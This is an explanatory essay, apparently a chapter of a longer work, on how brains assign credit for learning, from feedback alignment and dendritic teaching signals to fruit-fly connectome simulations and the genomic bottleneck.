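Cells can still learn from a single broadcast reward if their activity varies at random, as in the model of the finch's song. Suppose A and B each vary by 0.1 up or down, and the reward is the resulting rise in the output. Each cell multiplies its own variation by the reward. Averaged over the four possible combinations, the product is 0.02 for A and −0.01 for B. These are in the same proportion as the outgoing weights, so the cells find the right direction without feedback wiring specific to each cell.

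Noise from other cells makes this method slow. In a network of 10,000 cells that each affect the output with a weight of 1, a cell's own variation contributes 0.01 to the product on every trial, while the variation of the other 9,999 contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The average of that noise shrinks to the size of the signal after about 10,000 trials, whereas backpropagation finds every cell's share in one trial.

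*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (Feng and Du, 2026) describes how recently active synapses may keep a short-lived chemical mark, called an eligibility trace, so that a later burst of dopamine changes only the marked synapses. The mark narrows down which synapses to change and bridges the delay before a reward, but all the marked synapses still receive the same signal. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett of MIT says that learning from such broadcast signals works but is inefficient, because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal."

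### What the cortex would need

Cell A's share of the error depended on its outgoing weight of 2. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second connection, also with a strength of 2, to bring the error back. If learning changed the forward weight to 2.1, the backward weight would have to change too. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) calls this need for a matched backward network the main reason that backpropagation is biologically implausible. Anatomists have found little evidence of such symmetry.

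Timing is another obstacle. A computer first runs the network forwards and then sends errors backwards, but cortical cells send signals up and down at the same time. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that activity from higher areas could therefore interfere with sensory responses in lower ones. A cell receiving both would have no obvious way to tell an error from a sight or sound. The errors also have signs, −2 for A and +1 for B, but a cell's firing rate cannot go below zero.

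Many cortical circuits also contain loops, so a mistake may depend on what a cell did earlier. The standard extension of backpropagation to such networks needs a record of past activity, including activity in cells that a given cell is not connected to. Even a gradient that reaches the right synapse may arrive irregularly. *On the stability of learning* (2026) shows mathematically that intermittent gradient signals can make learning unstable, and that this instability worsens as useful feedback becomes rarer.

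### Random feedback, bursts and settling

Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) showed that the backward weights do not have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. If these are 1 for cell A and 0.5 for cell B, the cells receive −1 and −0.5 instead of −2 and +1, so B's signal has the wrong sign. With a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weights rise to 1.1 and 1.05, and the loss still falls from 0.5 to 0.36 even if the outgoing weights stay the same.

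Over many examples, learning brings the outgoing weights into rough agreement with the random feedback, which improves the error signals. If the cortex works this way, forward and backward connections need not match at birth, but they should become more alike as an animal learns. Feedback alignment has not scaled well. Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that it and several related methods did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

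Other theories rely on the shape of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Signals from the senses mostly arrive near the cell body, while signals from higher areas mostly arrive on the apical dendrites, branches that reach up towards the surface of the cortex. A cell might therefore separate the two streams by location instead of by time. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) describes a network built on this idea. The network's cells still compared dendritic activity in two successive phases, although the paper suggests that inhibitory cells sensitive to bursts might make the comparison instead.

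Payeur and colleagues (2021) removed the need for separate phases by using bursts to signal errors. In their model, a cell produces events, each either a single impulse or a burst. Sensory input sets the rate of events, and feedback to the apical dendrites sets the share that are bursts. Suppose a cell produces 10 events a second, of which 20% are normally bursts. If feedback raises the share to 30%, the cell produces one more burst a second than usual, and its recently active synapses strengthen. If the share drops to 10%, it produces one fewer, and they weaken. The cell thus receives an error of +1 or −1 without negative firing, and can keep sending its sensory message. The model predicts that feedback should change the share of bursts largely independently of the rate of events, and that synapses should strengthen or weaken depending on whether this share is above or below its recent average.

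Song and colleagues (2024) propose a larger departure, which they call prospective configuration. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. In their scheme, the correct outcome first acts on the output cells, and activity throughout the network settles into a compromise between that outcome and the network's initial prediction. The weights then change to make the new pattern permanent.

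Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an injured ear keeps it from hearing the water, but it still smells the salmon. Suppose one hidden cell connects the sight to both expectations, and every weight and activity starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the expected sound to 0.64. It also wrongly lowers the expected smell to 0.80, because it weakens the connection from the sight of the river to the hidden cell, which both expectations share.

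In a simple version of prospective configuration, the hidden cell settles at the activity h that minimises

½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The three terms are the mismatches with the sight of the river, the missing sound and the smell of salmon. The minimum is at h = ⅔. At this activity the predicted smell is too weak, so the connection to smell strengthens while the other two weaken. With a learning rate of 0.5, the expected sound drops to 0.65, about as far as before, but the expected smell drops only to 0.93.

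In Song and colleagues' simulations, this reduced interference helped their networks outperform backpropagation when examples came one at a time, when data were scarce, when the right answers changed, and when the networks learned several tasks in turn. These situations were chosen to resemble an animal's. The scheme also reproduced an experiment in which rats learned to fear a light and a noise presented together before a shock, then became more afraid of the light after hearing the noise alone without a shock. A network trained by backpropagation did not show this increase, but other theories of animal learning can also explain the rats' behavior. The scheme is slow on an ordinary computer because the network must settle again for every example.

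If Song and colleagues are right about prospective configuration, the activity of hidden cells should move towards its learned pattern before the synapses change. The theory is still compatible with objectives, since the changes in activity and in synaptic weights both reduce the same total mismatch.

### An experiment that fixed each cell's role

Testing any of these theories requires knowing which error a cell ought to receive, but in most tasks nobody knows whether more activity in a particular cell would help or harm the animal. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) decided themselves which effect a cell's activity would have. The work comes from Harnett's laboratory, and *Nature* published it in February 2026. "Vectorized" means that different cells receive different signals, whereas a scalar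 signal is a single number shared by all cells.

According to the January 2025 preprint, the researchers chose eight or ten cells in each of six mice and randomly divided them into two equal groups. All were pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. A computer converted their activity into the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group, called P+, rotated the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other, P−, rotated it away. A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. At the start of each session, the researchers recorded the cells without any task, and on the first day they used this recording to set a target that would give a 50% success rate by chance.

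The mice succeeded on an average of 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. They succeeded mainly by reducing the activity of the P− cells, while the P+ cells maintained theirs. The two groups were mixed in the same patch of cortex and had been equally active on the first day, so the mice could not have succeeded by raising or lowering activity everywhere.

Meanwhile, a microscope recorded a fluorescent calcium signal at two heights on each cell's main dendrite, near the cell body and near the top. Most events appeared at both heights, but their relative size varied. For each cell, Francioni and colleagues fitted a line to predict the upper event's size from the lower one's, then measured each event's residual, its distance above or below the line. If the line predicts 5 and the upper event measures 7, the residual is +2, and the dendrite has amplified the event.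 A measurement of 4 gives −1. These residuals fell sharply under anaesthesia, which reduces input from higher areas, so they seem to reflect signals arriving at the top of the cell.

The researchers first checked whether the residuals contained information that the cell body's activity did not. In about a fifth of 466 cell recordings, activity in the surrounding cells predicted the residual. In those recordings, a simple classifier could tell amplified from weakened events 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Combined across cells, the residuals also distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials, with 63% accuracy just after the outcome and 57% in the two seconds before it.

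The crucial comparison was between P+ and P− cells. If every dendrite received the same error signal, both groups should show larger residuals at the same times. But P+ dendrites were relatively amplified while the pattern was turning towards the target, and P− dendrites while it was turning away. The average residuals, in standard deviations, were:

| Period | P+ cells | P− cells |
|---|---|---|
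| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

All six mice showed the reversal. It remained when the researchers analyzed only cells whose bodies were equally active in both kinds of period, which makes it less likely that the dendritic activity merely reflected the cells' output.

In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− dendrites disappeared, and the mice did not learn. They succeeded on 51% of trials early in training and 56% later, neither distinguishable from chance.

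### How much the dendrite experiment settles

The intervention was less selective than ideal because the light also cut the overall rate of events in the recorded cells by nearly 80%. Francioni and colleagues partly allowed for this by setting the target from activity recorded with the light on, so the mice did not have to reach a level that the quieter cells could not produce. But such a large drop in activity might still impair learning for reasons unrelated to error signals.

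The effects are also small, with the P+ and P− averages differing by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. Each of the six mice had at most five cells of each kind, so there were at most 30 P+ cells. The test for periods of falling error includes 292 P+ measurements, so it must include the same cells on different days, and repeated measurements of one cell are not independent. The agreement among all six mice is therefore more convincing than the very small p-values.

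Francioni and colleagues did not measure synapses, and they acknowledge that the signals might help the cells compute from moment to moment without changing any synapse. Exchanging the roles of the two groups of cells after the mice had learned the task could test whether these are teaching signals. A teaching signal should change sign soon after the exchange, before the cells' own activity has adjusted, whereas a signal that follows habitual activity should change only after that adjustment.

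The result does not identify the algorithm. The residuals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was, which differs from ordinary backpropagation. The researchers think their data could also fit target propagation, in which higher areas send each cell a desired level of activity instead of an error. The signal might come from higher cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine or from local circuits. The reward also depended on the activity of the cells being imaged, so no error had to travel back through several layers. Prince, Eyono and colleagues (2021), in *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already warned that typical laboratory tasks may not require credit assignment through many layers.

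Even with these limits, the experiment provides evidence that comparisons between trained networks and brains do not. The cells' roles were arbitrary, so neither evolution nor the animal's earlier life could have assigned them, yet the dendritic signals came to differ in the way the roles implied.

### Climbing fibres in the cerebellum

Outside the cortex, neuroscientists have long had a candidate for a dedicated teaching signal in the climbing fibres of the cerebellum, which helps to adjust movements. Each Purkinje cell there receives well over 100,000 weak inputs from parallel fibres but usually only one climbing fibre, whose input is very strong. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus independently proposed that the climbing fibre determines which of the cell's other inputs change. In Albus's version, which Masao Ito later supported with experiments, a parallel-fibre synapse weakens if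 it is active at about the same time as the climbing fibre.

Suppose a puff of air to the eye regularly follows a tone. The puff activates climbing fibres, and the synapses that were active during the tone weaken. The Purkinje cells then fire less at the tone, which releases the cells they inhibit and makes the eyelid close in time for the puff. In this theory, the wiring avoids much of the credit assignment problem because learning happens in one layer of synapses and each Purkinje cell receives its own teaching signal.

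Researchers still dispute both halves of the theory. Schonewille and colleagues (2011) found that mice with mutations that blocked this weakening could learn several movement tasks normally, so other forms of plasticity must be able to support that learning. Kostadinov and colleagues (2019) found that climbing fibres respond to rewards and to cues that predict them, as well as to errors. A climbing fibre also fires only about once a second at rest, so it cannot lower its rate much to signal a negative error, a limitation it shares with dopamine cells.

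The causal evidence that climbing fibres carry a teaching signal has grown stronger. Silva and colleagues (2024) found that even subtle reductions in climbing-fibre signals stopped mice from learning to blink in response to a cue that preceded a puff of air. The cerebellum therefore provides a good example of a physical teaching signal that reaches particular cells, though it is still uncertain what the signal measures and which synapses it changes.

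### Place fields formed in a single step

Gradient descent usually makes many small corrections, whereas a cell in the hippocampus can acquire a new place field, the area in which it fires, after a single plateau potential. This is a large and unusually long electrical response in the cell's dendrites. Bittner and colleagues (2017) studied the process in mice running on a treadmill. Inputs that were active within a few seconds before or after the plateau potential become stronger, and on the next lap the cell fires around the place where it occurred.

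Hebbian plasticity normally requires two cells to be active within a fraction of a second of each other. Here the window lasts seconds, which is the timescale of behaviour, so researchers call the process behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres a second, inputs active three seconds before the plateau represent a place 60 centimetres back along the track. These inputs can be strengthened even if they did not help to cause the plateau. Because the strengthening extends further back in time than forward, the cell tends to fire before the mouse reaches the place where the plateau occurred.

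This is awkward for a gradient theory because the change is large, and the condition for lowering a loss guarantees success only for small changes. The cell also doesn't appear to compare an output with a target. For storing a single experience, speed may matter more than careful correction, since an animal that found food once would gain little from a rule that needed hundreds of visits.

Later work weakens this contrast. Milstein and colleagues (2021) found that if a cell already has a place field, a plateau elsewhere weakens the old inputs as it strengthens new ones, so the field can move. Grienberger and Magee (2022) found that more place cells came to fire near a reward as mice learned its location, and that inhibiting input from part of the entorhinal cortex largely prevented this. They propose that this input acts as an instructive signal by making plateaus more likely at useful places.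 The hippocampus may therefore have a signal that selects what to learn, even if each cell learns it in one large step.

A loss defined afterwards to fit these large steps would be trivial, so a useful objective would have to predict where the plateaus will occur, for example from how surprising or rewarding a place is.

### Must useful plasticity follow a gradient?

Feng and Du argue that brains have no central teacher that supplies explicit errors, and that local rules such as Hebbian plasticity lack a global objective function. On this view, the search for backpropagation in the cortex starts from the wrong model. Richards and Kording (2023) argue nearly the opposite, that the study of plasticity has always been about gradients. If many small synaptic changes together improve behaviour, they must on balance point down the gradient of whatever loss measures that behaviour, whether or not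 any cell calculates the gradient.

Feng and Du disagree with Richards and Kording less than it first appears. Feng and Du accept that a broadcast chemical signal can approximate gradient descent when it correlates with the objective, but they object to exact, layer-by-layer errors. Richards and Kording's argument doesn't require such errors, since it also holds for a network that learns slowly from random variation and a single reward. For small changes, the argument is close to a mathematical truth, so it is hard to deny but of limited use to experimenters.

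A change can point almost at right angles to the gradient and still improve performance. If the cosine of the angle between a learning rule's change and the steepest downhill direction is 0.01, a small step improves performance only a hundredth as much as a step of the same length straight downhill. It therefore matters how closely a brain's changes follow the gradient.

The direction of steepest descent on a cost function depends on how one measures the size of a change. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* compares two theories of how a cell adjusts its response to input. They use the same cost function but predict different changes because they measure distance differently. So if a cell departed from one predicted path, it could still be reducing that cost.

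Researchers can also use gradients without claiming that brains compute them. Sörensen and colleagues, whose model predicted changes in the visual cortex of trained monkeys, use gradient descent to work out how a network should change to do a task better. They accept that the biological mechanism may be different. Their result supports the idea that the circuit as a whole changes to meet an objective, but it doesn't show how errors reach each synapse.

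Participants in the workshop described by Prince and colleagues agreed that good credit assignment probably requires at least a rough approximation of gradient descent on some objective, and that this objective is largely unknown. Like Marblestone and colleagues, they thought it likely that brain regions have different objectives, which may cooperate or compete. Some synaptic changes keep a cell's activity within a workable range rather than serve learning, and no existing technique can follow large numbers of synapses in a living animal closely enough to distinguish these changes from learning.

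Bredenberg and Savin find it attractive to treat the brain as a collection of systems with partly overlapping goals. This could explain why a synapse can do without information from distant circuits, since it would only have to improve a local objective. But progress on one objective may undo progress on another, so following local gradients does not necessarily improve behaviour. Feng and Du may well be right that there is no single brain-wide cost function, but the mouse experiment suggests that cortical cells can still receive signals suited to their own roles in a particular task.

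## The fruit fly brain and what wiring explains without learning

Theories of credit assignment try to explain how experience brings each synapse to the right strength. A circuit that develops correctly needs much less of this adjustment. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is good for studying such circuits because much of its behaviour is innate and researchers have mapped the nerve cells and connections in its central brain. This map, called a connectome, covers more than 125,000 cells and 50 million synapses.

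### A simulated brain with no training

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a simulation of 127,400 cells without training it on any task. Every simulated cell follows the same rules. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there after a disturbance. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the cell fires an impulse and resets. The impulse pushes the voltage of each connected cell up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. The direction depends on the chemical transmitter that earlier work predicted the sending cell releases.

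Most of the model's settings came from previous measurements and models of fly cells. The only free parameter was the push from a single synapse, which the researchers set at 0.275 millivolts. An impulse that arrives through 100 synapses gives a push of 27.5 millivolts, but the push fades faster than the voltage can respond, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The cell needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it takes two such impulses arriving together.

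A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor cell called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing cells, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 runs. But they had set the model's free number using MN9's response to sugar, so the model's predictions about other cells are better evidence.

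To test these, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of cell in real flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift this segment, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95 and was wrong about four. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were right. That figure is somewhat inflated, because most cell types in the light experiment do not move the proboscis. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%. Excluding this experiment, 84% of the model's predictions were right.

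Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Ir94e taste cells, named after a receptor they carry, respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that their activity attracts flies. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding but would not stop the response to strong sugar. In real flies, activating them reduced proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution but did not stop feeding on a solution 20 times as strong, whereas activating bitter-sensing cells stopped feeding on the stronger solution too.

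The model also did well on grooming. When the researchers activated 147 simulated touch-sensitive cells of the antenna, the model identified members of every cell type already known to make a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of these sensory cells connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite that cell, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both would, and recordings confirmed the prediction. In the simulation, three inhibitory cells block the second group's effect, but this explanation still needs testing in flies. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) has since mapped the circuits that aim grooming at the part of the head that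 was touched.

The connectome came from one fly, but the predictions held in others. The wiring that matters for these behaviours must therefore be similar across flies, as we would expect if genes largely determine it. But the mapped fly was an adult, so we cannot tell from its connectome which synapses experience had already changed.

### What the untrained model gets wrong

Simulated cells stay silent until something excites them, whereas many real cells fire without any stimulus. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model failed to predict this. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell, which connects to a cell that promotes feeding. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Phantom works by stopping the second cell from inhibiting the third. In the model, the second cell was already silent, so inhibiting it had no effect.

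A second failure involved Usnea, a cell type that was unimportant in the model but that flies need for normal feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides in these cells, feeding was impaired, as it had been when they silenced the cells.

The model also depends on chemistry that a wiring diagram does not contain. Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate, one of the fly's transmitters, inhibits cells. When they assumed instead that it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation, and the false-alarm rate in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%. The model leaves out hunger and other internal states, and its timing may be imprecise, although a similar model has reproduced the behaviour of an attractor network in the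 fly.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* offers a possible reason why such a crude model works. In that paper's simulations, activity is best described by small, independent groups of cells, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it, even though short paths connect almost any two cells in the fly brain. If real fly brains work this way, a model can get feeding right while getting much of the rest of the brain wrong. Experimenters would have to stimulate cells across the brain to find out.

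### Adding an objective to the wiring

Detecting motion depends on when signals arrive. A connectome shows where a cell's excitation and inhibition come from, but not how long they take. Suppose a cell receives immediate excitation from one point in the visual field and delayed inhibition from the point above it. A bright edge moving upwards reaches the lower point first, so the cell responds before any inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards reaches the upper point first, and the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels it. The cell therefore detects upward motion. Without the delay, it would respond to both directions.

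Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used an objective to fill this gap. They built a network of 45,669 cells of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which cells connect and through how many synapses, and data on gene activity determined whether nearly every connection excites or inhibits. The 734 remaining unknowns were the response speed and resting voltage of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, even a network that repeated the same connections across the visual field would have had more than three million unknowns.

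The researchers found the 734 numbers by gradient descent. The objective was to estimate the direction and speed of movement at every point in clips from an animated film. A small second network converted the cells' activity into an estimate, but it received activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established for 32 cell types whether each responds more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction of the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified two well-known families of cells, T4 and T5, as motion detectors, and the cells that supply them as insensitive to direction. To find out where this accuracy came from, the researchers removed parts of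 the wiring or the training:

| Version of the model | Brightening or darkening | Sensitivity to direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random settings | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Signs and cell-to-cell connections but no synapse counts, trained | Good | Good | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect, trained | Poor | Poor | Poor |

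The signs of the connections were enough to predict whether a cell responds more strongly to brightening or darkening. Predicting motion detection required both the detailed wiring and the objective, and predicting a cell's preferred direction also required the number of synapses.

Gradient descent stood in for whatever process sets the real values, which could be natural selection acting on genes, so the training does not show that flies learn to detect motion. If selection does set them, the objective would explain why the cells have their properties, even though no signal in the fly's brain represents that objective.

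The wiring and the objective also did not always lead to the same solution. For the T4 cells that detect upward motion in real flies, some models predicted the correct direction, some predicted the opposite one, and others showed no preference. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group's error was less than half a percent lower than that of the reversed group. In the reversed models, two types of input cell had also swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. Recording from the T4 cells would therefore be enough to identify the right group of models, and would also reveal the properties of the input cells.

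### How much activity a connectome determines

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how far a connectome determines a network's activity. A cell that excites itself through ten synapses can behave differently with the same wiring diagram, depending on how strong the synapses are. If each synapse passes on 5% of the cell's activity, the activity halves at every step and soon disappears. If each passes on 10%, the activity continues indefinitely, and the cell can serve as a memory. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises theoretical work on this question, which found that a connectome often allows many patterns of activity, but that recording a small share of the cells can reveal which one occurs.

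How much a connectome leaves undetermined also depends on how densely the cells connect. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain, copied its connections but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. When cells had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between the activity of matching cells in the original and the copy was 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it was 0.38. A sparse connectome leaves fewer ways to do the task, much as a harder task does in Cao and Yamins's argument. When the researchers also gave the copies rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

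Wiring can also suggest what a circuit is for before anyone has chosen an objective. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system that they probably signal the orientation of what the fly sees. Hubel and Wiesel found cells with this property in the visual cortex by recording from them. Seung made his prediction in advance, so recordings from these fly cells could test it.

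### About twenty kinds of teaching signal

Flies do learn, for example, that an odour comes before food. Neither simulation can reproduce this because its connections do not change as it runs. Shiu and colleagues also treat dopamine as an ordinary excitatory transmitter, so in their model it cannot change the strength of a synapse.

The mushroom body is the fly's centre for learning associations. Marblestone notes in an Asterisk essay that about 20 kinds of dopamine cell send signals to its different compartments. Their activity can reflect a combination of features of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, external events. The fly therefore has many possible teaching signals, while a standard TD learner has one.

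Separate signals can preserve information that a single score would lose. Suppose an odour comes before sugar half the time and before an electric shock the other half, with sugar worth +1 and a shock −1. A learner with one score would settle at 0, the same value it would give to an odour that predicted nothing. If one compartment learned about sugar and another about shocks, they would store values of +0.5 and −0.5. A starving fly could then give more weight to the sugar value and approach the odour, while a well-fed fly could avoid it. Critics of scalar reward claimed this advantage for separate scores.

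Marblestone sees the arrangement as a hint that brains have long used many innate signals to train many predictors, as the theory of a steering subsystem proposes. The number of dopamine cell types cannot establish this, because it also depends on what each type teaches and whether it signals a prediction error. But researchers can use the connectome to trace which inputs reach each type and work out what its teaching signal might depend on. They can then stimulate that type alone and test what the fly learns.

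### Fitting a brain into a genome

Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. In his view, animals are born with highly structured connections, which also explains why they learn quickly from few examples. As examples of innate abilities, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, cite spiders that build webs soon after birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites newly hatched turtles that head for the sea.

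The genome cannot list all of an animal's neural connections, at least in a large brain. A human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, and a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording just one bit per connection would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity, and a real list would also have to specify which cells each connection joins. Zador concludes that the genome must instead hold compact rules for building the wiring, a constraint he calls the "genomic bottleneck".

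The same figures led Lillicrap and Kording to recommend studying how brains learn. The figures rule out only a genome that lists every connection. They are consistent with both views, because the compact rules might specify particular circuits, a way of learning, or both. Zador's stronger claim, that most behaviour is innate, depends on evidence about what animals can do before they have had a chance to learn.

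The fly's visual system shows how compact such rules could be. It repeats nearly the same circuit hundreds of times, once for each small patch of the visual field. Lappalainen and colleagues could therefore describe the layout of 1.5 million connections with 2,355 synapse counts and 604 signs. They assumed the repetition was perfect, though in real flies it is only approximate. A genome could encode the wiring in a similarly compact form, with a rule such as "cells of this type connect to cells of that type one column away".

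Shuvaev and colleagues studied the bottleneck in artificial networks by treating the genome as a compressed description of a network's weights that loses some detail. In their scheme, learning is an inner loop that adjusts the weights within one lifetime, and evolution is an outer loop that improves the compressed description passed to the next generation. They present this as an explanation of how a comparatively simple genome can produce a complex circuit that works with minimal learning.

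A description can be much smaller than the network it produces. Connecting each of 1,000 cells to each of 1,000 others takes a million weights. If the cells on each side belong to 20 types and the weight depends only on the two types, 400 numbers and a list of the cells' types are enough. This description leaves out any differences between cells of the same type, and learning would have to restore the ones that mattered. Innate structure is therefore a starting point for learning as well as an alternative to it. The calculation doesn't show that real genomes compress circuits the way the simulated ones do.

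### Is evolution a learning algorithm?

Someone who thinks objectives explain intelligence could accept all this and reply that evolution is a learning algorithm whose objective is fitness (success in leaving offspring). Innate wiring would then also be a product of optimisation.

There is a real mathematical likeness. According to the Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary biology, if offspring inherit a trait unchanged, then over one generation

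change in the average trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

Suppose half the flies in a population avoid a poisonous plant and half do not. Those that avoid it leave 1.2 offspring on average, and the others leave 0.8. The covariance between avoiding the plant and number of offspring is 0.1, and the average number of offspring is 1, so the share of flies that avoid the plant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The learning rule in the model of finch song has a similar form. Averaged over many attempts, it shifts the song in proportion to the covariance between the reward and the bird's random variations. Both processes produce variants and keep more of what worked, without having to calculate a gradient.

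Learning changes the synapses of one animal, whereas selection changes how common different genes are in a population. Selection also receives far less information. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares the problem to running a business in which the only feedback on billions of decisions is a single bit, whether the business goes bankrupt. Evolution can still find good solutions by comparing many individuals over many generations, but this is slow and inefficient. The essay describes a slow outer process, which depends on real outcomes such as death, and a faster inner process, which learns from a substitute that may be misleading.

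What counts as fit also keeps changing, as Bengio pointed out. A fly's brain doesn't have to represent the fly's fitness, so there may be no signal for a neuroscientist to record or alter. Researchers can change the outer objective by breeding only from flies with a chosen trait, but they would see the effect only in later generations.

The likeness also gives no reason to think that animals try to maximise their fitness. The essay quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection preserves mechanisms that helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, and those mechanisms run whether or not they still help. In the experiments by Shiu and colleagues, flies extended the proboscis when light activated certain brain cells, although there was nothing to eat.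 Activity in a fly's feeding circuit had usually coincided with food, much as the coin in CoinRun had always been at the end of the level during training.

Calling evolution a learning algorithm therefore does little to explain a particular circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues could not have set the 734 numbers in their model from fitness alone. They had to propose a specific function, detecting motion, that selection might have favoured in this part of the brain. That proposal could have failed, because its predictions about individual cells could be checked against existing recordings.
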